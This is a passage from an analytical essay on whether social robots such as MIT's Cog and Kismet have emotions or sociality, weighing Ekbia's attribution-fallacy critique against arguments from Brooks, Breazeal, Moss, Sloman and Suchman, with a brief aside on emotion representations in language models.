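Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies how people relate to computers, visited Cog early in the project. Brooks quotes her account from *Life on the Screen*. Cog turned its head to follow her, and she was embarrassed to find that this made her happy. She caught herself competing with another visitor for the robot's attention. For years she had mentally put quotation marks around Brooks's word "creatures", but with Cog the quotation marks disappeared. She had acted as though Cog were another being, "despite my continuing skepticism about this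 research project".

Turkle's reaction was involuntary, and her opinion of the research didn't change. She experienced the Generalized Eliza Effect without committing the Attribution Fallacy. Something similar happened to the students who programmed Kismet. When a colleague restarted its vision system from another room, the robot calibrated its eyes by swinging them as far as they would go right, left, up and down. The students usually found this unsettling, although they knew exactly why the eyes were moving.

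Cases like these suggest the fallacy is less common than the effect. Guilt and apologies show how people felt and behaved, but a person can apologize to a chair she has bumped into without thinking it minds. Breazeal and Aryananda do not report whether the women believed Kismet was sad. Brooks thinks robots can briefly fool people, but that "we do not stay fooled for long". He adds that people treat robots more like dust mites than like dogs.

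The designers had hoped people would do more than respond by reflex. Breazeal and Scassellati, in *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, wrote that for social interaction a person "must believe that the robot has beliefs, desires, and intentions". Turkle's visit suggests that they overstated what interaction requires, because it was enough for her to behave as if Cog had noticed her. But their aim supports Ekbia's view that researchers bear most of the blame, because the designers were trying to produce the belief that visitors ended up with.

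The literary scholar Kathleen Woodward defends sympathy for machines in *Structures of Feeling, "New" Feelings*, citing a character in Douglas Coupland's novel *Microserfs* who is angry that Japanese car factories turn off the lights and leave their robots to work in the dark. Woodward considers such sympathy an ordinary part of living with technology. Her view seems right for reactions like Turkle's, which involve no false belief, but it gives no reason to think that working in the dark bothers the robots.

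### Brooks's reply: people are machines too

Brooks argues that people are machines because the human body, including the brain, is a collection of molecules interacting by rules. Since people have emotions, he concludes that a machine can have them and that people could in principle build one that does. He supports this with a thought experiment in which engineers build an exact copy of a person, which surely has feelings, and then change it gradually until it is made of silicon and steel but still functions as the person did.

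This is a good answer to anyone who says that no machine could ever feel, but it is much weaker support for the idea that Kismet does. The thought experiment starts with everything that goes on inside a person and preserves its function throughout, while Kismet's designers started with a simplified model and a face. Brooks himself says of the robots of the time that "For us the emotions are not real", and asks whether "emotion" might be like "flying", a word people apply to airplanes even though airplanes don't flap their wings.

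Brooks also says that people "overanthropomorphize humans, who are after all mere machines". He means that people apply a double standard, looking for hidden mechanisms in a robot while taking one another's feelings for granted. He has a point, since nobody observes another person's fear directly. But people have evidence besides faces, because they know fear from their own case and other people have the same kind of brain. If Brooks is right that people read too much into each other, that is also a reason to trust their reading of Kismet less.

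### Functional emotions and shallow models

Breazeal and Brooks made a more modest case in a 2005 chapter that Moss (2016) quotes and criticizes in *Genes, affect, and reason*. They denied that a robot's emotions were "fake", though they did not claim that these would be indistinguishable from an animal's. They argued that the emotions do for the robot what natural emotions do for a living creature, directing its attention to what is important and helping it cope with an unpredictable world. On this view, Kismet's fear deserves the name because it gets the robot away from things that might damage it.

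Moss replies that "artificial affect is affect in name only". Human emotions grew out of reproduction, status and child-rearing as well as survival, and they work through hormones and old brain structures that no robot has. Disgust evolved to stop people from swallowing toxins and comes with nausea, whereas Breazeal and Brooks define Kismet's version as "signaling rejection of an unwanted stimulus".

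Much of this shows that robot emotions differ from human ones, which Breazeal and Brooks had already granted. Moss's prediction that robots "will not enter our intellectual world" also looks wrong now, at least for AI in general, since models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. The example of disgust is a stronger objection. A vending machine that returns a bent coin and flashes a light also signals rejection of an unwanted stimulus. If that is enough to meet the functional definition of disgust, it isn't interesting that Kismet meets it. Breazeal and Brooks could answer that Kismet's disgust, unlike the vending machine's response, is part of a system in which drives and competing emotions affect one another. That is a fair reply, but their case would then depend on the whole system, and they would have to say how much of such a system disgust requires.

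Aaron Sloman and Matthias Scheutz, both listed in Ekbia's bibliography, worked on that question. Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, had no objection to shallow models of emotion in entertainment, and thought that building them could be a step toward deeper ones. But he did not think a model was a plausible account of human or animal emotion just because it entertained people. In *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, he, Scheutz and Ron Chrisley blamed much of the confusion in the field on authors who use the same words with different meanings. They added that some researchers want to understand natural emotions while others want to make useful artifacts, which is close to Ekbia's division between science and engineering.

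They wanted to define emotions by the kind of system that can have them. Guilt, for instance, pulls a person's attention back to something she did and interrupts her other thoughts. A system can have guilt in this sense only if it can reflect on its past and lose some control over that reflection. Kismet's nine processes include nothing like this. Its fear is a better candidate, since an animal's fear may also consist largely of detecting a threat and getting away.

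In *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, Scheutz proposes experiments to find out what such states do for an agent. A suitable experiment for Kismet would compare the robot with a version that had the same face and drives but no emotion processes, and measure which kept its drives in the comfortable range longer. Breazeal's tests of the face and the voice recognizer included no such comparison, so the claim that emotions helped Kismet function is plausible but untested.

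The roboticist Ronald Arkin avoids the dispute by asking what "emotions", however defined, let a robot do that it could not do otherwise. He prefers the word "motivation", which biologists who study animal behavior generally use. Breazeal drew on the same biologists and could have used their word with little change to the engineering. That would have made the robot's states sound less like a person's, though its face could still have given visitors that impression.

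### The same question about language models

Large language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can produce the language of distress whether or not they feel any, and their words are no better evidence of emotion than Kismet's face. But no programmer wrote a fear variable that a critic could point to, so researchers have to look for such states. Ala Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, located internal representations that the models use to infer emotions from text, and steered the output by altering representations of how a situation is appraised. These representations affect what the models write, but a system might recognize emotions without having any. Companies disagree about what to do in the meantime. Anthropic, which says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, banned sustained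 and needless cruelty toward them, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026), he also considers it "very dangerous" to protect their welfare, because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This second argument is about safety, and would be just as strong if the models did suffer. Ekbia's argument doesn't settle the disagreement, since it is a reason to discount a model's complaints as evidence of suffering but doesn't show that the model isn't suffering.

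## Whether sociality belongs to the robot or to the relationship

In 2008 Ekbia treated people's readiness to see minds in things mainly as a source of error. When he returned to Cog and Kismet in his 2015 paper, *Heteronomous Humans and Autonomous Agents*, he also saw some good in it. The paper opens with Chris Butler, a Californian private investigator with a reality TV contract, whom police arrested in 2011 on charges that included burglary and drug crimes. Butler later remarked that people want to believe: "You give them a little, and they take it from there." Ekbia points out that this trait also underlies human social life, which relies on people attributing beliefs and intentions to one another.

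Ekbia criticizes what he calls autonomist AI, the attempt to build systems intelligent enough to act on their own yet simple enough for people to understand and control. He traces the tension between these aims back to Rousseau, who wanted citizens to obey only laws they had prescribed for themselves but also saw that people depend on others from birth. In his title, Ekbia calls humans "heteronomous", the opposite of autonomous, because of this dependence.

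### Three views of what a person or robot has

Ekbia thinks the trouble comes from a substantivist view, which treats intelligence, emotion, morality or expertise as a real property of the individual who has it. The opposing view is relational, and its radical version holds that such a property consists entirely of other people's judgments. On this version, a woman is an expert in medicine if medical experts judge her to be one, and she is intelligent if intelligent beings judge her to be so.

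Ekbia finds the radical version hard to defend because, in trying not to locate everything inside the individual, it overemphasizes what is outside. He says little more, but there are other objections. On this view, an impostor who fooled every doctor in a hospital would be a medical expert until she was found out. The Attribution Fallacy would also be impossible, since Kismet would be frightened as soon as enough of the right people thought it was.

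Ekbia prefers a version in which the property lies in performing and taking part with others, and depends on those others' abilities as well as the individual's. Being good company is a fair example, because a witty talker needs someone who gets the jokes, though she is still witty when she is alone. Ekbia describes the property as "the capability to interact and relate meaningfully with relevant others", and a substantivist could agree that individuals have such capabilities. The remaining dispute is over how much of a given performance comes from the individual and how much from the partner, which researchers can investigate case by case.

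One of Ekbia's examples shows why the distinction matters. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk like a specialist without being able to do the specialist's work. A journalist might acquire it by interviewing physicists, then discussing physics with them, and finally holding real conversations. The ability comes from a relationship, but the journalist keeps it afterwards. Language models have since learned to talk like specialists mostly from text, so long conversations with experts are apparently only one way to acquire the ability.

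### Cog's supplements

The paper includes two pictures of Cog, one with its "supplements" and one without. The supplements are the people, devices and infrastructure that supported the robot, and Ekbia complains that the media left them out and presented Cog as a solitary, autonomous agent. He says coverage of chess matches between people and computers similarly ignores the humans who stand in for the machine at the board, the analysts and the spectators. For the chess comparison, he refers to *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman.

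Roboticists usually call a robot autonomous if nobody is steering it, so a robot can be autonomous in this sense while relying on a lot of equipment. Brooks notes that the humanoid robots of the time got their electricity from a wall socket and didn't need to find or save energy. People rely on farms and power stations too, as Ekbia's title implies, so the pictures aren't evidence that Cog was less autonomous than a person. But they do show that someone who sees only the solitary robot can't tell which of its apparent abilities are its own.

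Ekbia takes the word "supplement" from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who used it to mean both an extra added to something already complete and a substitute that takes a thing's place. A power cable is an extra, but a person who does part of the robot's task while the robot gets the credit is a substitute, which is much more damaging to a claim about what the robot can do. Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi use the term "heteromation" for a similar arrangement in the wider economy, where people at the margins of a machine do, without pay, what it cannot do, and the machine gets the credit.

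Drawing on staged encounters with Kismet and two other machines, Suchman (2011) argues that a robot's life is bound up with the labor of the humans around it. She also compares robots with laboratory animals, which biologists make steadily more standardized and replicable, while a humanoid robot becomes an individual. This difference makes results from Kismet harder for outsiders to check, because another laboratory can order the same strain of mouse but not a second Kismet and the people who knew how to handle it.

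### Emotion as a state and as a loop

On the substantivist view, which Ekbia calls monadic, an emotion is a discrete state inside an individual, who can transmit it to someone else without loss. On the dyadic view, which he favors, emotion flows in an "affective loop" between two parties, and each one's response changes what the other feels next. He argues that Garry Kasparov, who was used to intimidating his opponents, lost to Deep Blue as much because he failed to draw the computer into such a loop as because of its power. This claim is hard to test, and chess programs have since become so strong that their power alone would explain a champion's defeat.

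Ekbia's main evidence comes from infancy. He quotes the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who said "There is no such thing as a baby", meaning that a baby cannot exist outside a relationship. He also quotes Peter Fonagy and colleagues, who argue that babies are not born with a sense of having a mind, but develop it through contact with more mature minds. Both claims are about how a self develops, and they are compatible with emotions being inner states, since a cold newborn cries even when alone.

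Ekbia then objects to a passage in which Breazeal and Scassellati explain how Kismet's drives feed its emotions. He says the emotions only reflect the drives and have little effect of their own. The psychologist Silvan Tomkins had argued that in humans, emotions act on drives, so that hunger becomes urgent when distress or enjoyment amplifies it, and fear or disgust can block it. The criticism is reasonable for the robot in that passage, whose emotions mainly determine its facial expression. It fits the later Kismet less well, since strong fear could make that robot close its eyes and turn away.

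Ekbia considers Kismet's lack of shame more serious, since many psychologists and anthropologists believe that shame regulates social behavior. But Breazeal could have added a tenth process that lowered the robot's eyes and head whenever something interrupted its enjoyment. That process would have been as much an inner state as the other nine, so if Ekbia is right about loops, the missing emotion can't be the main problem.

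Ekbia's charge that the design was monadic is only half right. Kismet's emotions were variables inside one machine, but Breazeal meant the machine to work with a person, and she told Feed that "Kismet was designed to be a human-robot system, not just a robot". The passage Ekbia quotes comes from a study of how a person and the robot respond to each other.

### Kismet and its caretaker

In *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker* (2000), Breazeal and Scassellati tested whether Kismet's expressions could help a person keep an interaction at the right intensity. They recorded the robot's drives and emotions while an experimenter showed it her face, waved a hand or moved a toy. The software rated the intensity of each stimulus by the amount of motion, on a scale that ran to 2,000, and counted anything from 400 to 1,600 as acceptable.

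| Time in seconds | What the experimenter did | What Kismet's face showed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 | Kept her face out of view | Sadness |
| 10–58 | Moved her head slightly, as in conversation | Interest and happiness |
| 60–90 | Swayed back and forth | Disgust, later mixed with anger |
| 90–115 | Turned her face away | Interest |
| 115–135 | Faced the robot again | Happiness |
| 135–170 | Turned away | Sadness |
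| After 170 | Faced the robot again | Interest and happiness |

The loop worked, but the experimenter did nearly all of the regulating. In another session she waved her hand too vigorously, saw that the robot looked terrified, stopped until it looked less afraid, and then resumed more gently. Kismet provided a readable face, and its one remedy was to go to "sleep" if the stimulation went on too long, which blocked out the world and reset its drives.

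The experimenter also repeated the face session with a plush cow. The face detector registered the cow's face, so gentle movements made Kismet look happy and fast ones made it look disgusted. When she turned the cow around, the robot became "lonely". The sessions therefore show a loop between a person and a robot, but Kismet responded to a toy in the same way as it did to a woman.

A loop of mutual influence is easy to produce. LibreTexts' *Robotic Moments in Social Environment* recounts how Grey Walter, a pioneer of robotics, mounted lights on two of his light-sensitive "Tortoises" and put them in one room. Each machine's movement shifted its light, which altered the other's path. Walter wrote of a cooperative and competitive society. If mutual influence were enough for sociality, these two machines would have been social, so a defender of the relational view has to say what the partners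 in a loop must be able to do.

The experimenter also knew what each expression was supposed to mean, so the study couldn't show whether an ordinary person would respond as she did. Later work suggests many would. In *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*, Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues used a Sony robot dog that called for attention when too many new perceptions raised its arousal. Adults of different ages and backgrounds responded with care. Their responses are good evidence of people's social abilities but much weaker evidence of the robot's.

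Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues also used the word "relational", but in a weaker sense than Ekbia's. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog* describes how they introduced the two robots to sixty children aged 8 to 13 in the summer of 2001. The paper calls the robots "relational artifacts", meaning objects designed to appear to have states of mind that social contact affects, so a robot could fit the description without having any states of mind.

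### Cog's game with the eraser

Brooks gives an even clearer example of a person supplying a robot's social skill. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, he recalls that Breazeal was working with Cog so that the group could film how its arms behaved. When they watched the tape, she and the robot seemed to be taking turns picking up a whiteboard eraser and putting it down. In the version he told Feed, the object was a block. Breazeal moved it, Cog followed it with its eyes and tried to grab it, and then she moved it again.

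Nobody had programmed Cog to take turns, and probably nobody needed to, because a robot that reaches for whatever has just moved will reach after each of its partner's moves. If the partner waits for it to finish before moving the object again, the two will alternate. Breazeal did the waiting, and that made the exchange look like a game. Brooks says frankly that she was "pumping the available dynamics" and that a naive observer would credit the robot with a lot that it wasn't doing.

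Kismet later did some of the waiting itself. According to MIT CSAIL's *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues*, by 2000 it could exchange babble with one or two people, using pauses in their speech and the stage of the exchange to time its turns. More of the turn-taking skill belonged to the robot than in Cog's game, though engineers had built it in and Kismet had not learned it from its partners.

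### Infants, and when attribution is a fallacy

The roboticists had a good answer to the complaint that people were doing the robots' social work for them: parents do the same for infants. Brooks compares Breazeal to a mother leading her child through a game that it can't quite play, and adds that "The child is never as good as the human mother thinks it is." Breazeal and Scassellati cite the psychologist Kenneth Kaye, who argued that in early exchanges the mother supplies most or all of the meaning. A newborn doesn't know what its cry means to her, but she treats it as a message and responds consistently. The infant gradually learns which sounds bring which responses, and develops different cries for pain, fear and attention. Since nobody thinks this help disqualifies the infant as a social being, it shouldn't automatically disqualify a robot.

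That seems right, but the infant keeps what it learns. A baby who has learned to ask for attention at home can try it on a babysitter. Cog had no long-term memory in which to keep its game with Breazeal. *Closing Address* describes a plan to give a robot infant-like abilities and learning algorithms and let it acquire social competence through experience. In the caretaker study, the group had built the situation in which an infant learns, but Breazeal and Scassellati left learning from the caretaker to future work.

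Brooks extends the comparison to apes. Chimpanzees raised in human households are very different from wild ones, and he suggests that their human families take them slightly beyond what other chimpanzees could teach them. *Robot Visions* (Castañeda and Suchman, 2014) examines this grouping of primate, child and robot as figures of the "almost human". Its main case is Lucy, a robot orangutan that Steve Grand built hoping to give it a mind of its own. The grouping is risky because calling a robot a baby suggests that it will grow up as children do, which its builders still have to demonstrate.

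The comparison with infants also helps to reconcile Ekbia's warning about the Attribution Fallacy with his more favorable view of attribution in 2015. He doesn't explain how to tell helpful attribution from the fallacy. One way is to ask whether making the attribution helps it become true. A mother who hears a request in her newborn's cry is probably wrong about that cry, but her mistake helps the baby come to make real requests later. A visitor could spend a year crediting Kismet with wanting company without making it any truer, unless the robot learned from her. It is reasonable to treat a robot as a social partner in order to teach it, but taking that treatment as proof that the robot has already learned commits the fallacy.

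Being treated as a partner can change how others see a robot. In an experiment reported by Meltzoff (2010), infants watched a programmed robot imitate and communicate with an adult. They were more likely than other infants to follow its gaze afterwards, apparently because the exchange had convinced them it could see. The adult's behavior gave the robot social standing with the infants, but whether it could see still depended on its own equipment.

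Researchers could test how much of a social skill belongs to a robot by changing its partner. If Cog had kept taking turns with a stranger who didn't wait for it, the skill would have been at least partly its own. *Interaction Histories and Short Term Memory* (2012) takes a step in this direction. It describes a version of the childlike robot iCub that develops turn-taking through coordinated behavior and social feedback, using a record of its past interactions. The robot's designers didn't require it to understand anyone's intentions, reasoning that an infant can enjoy a person's company without understanding theirs.
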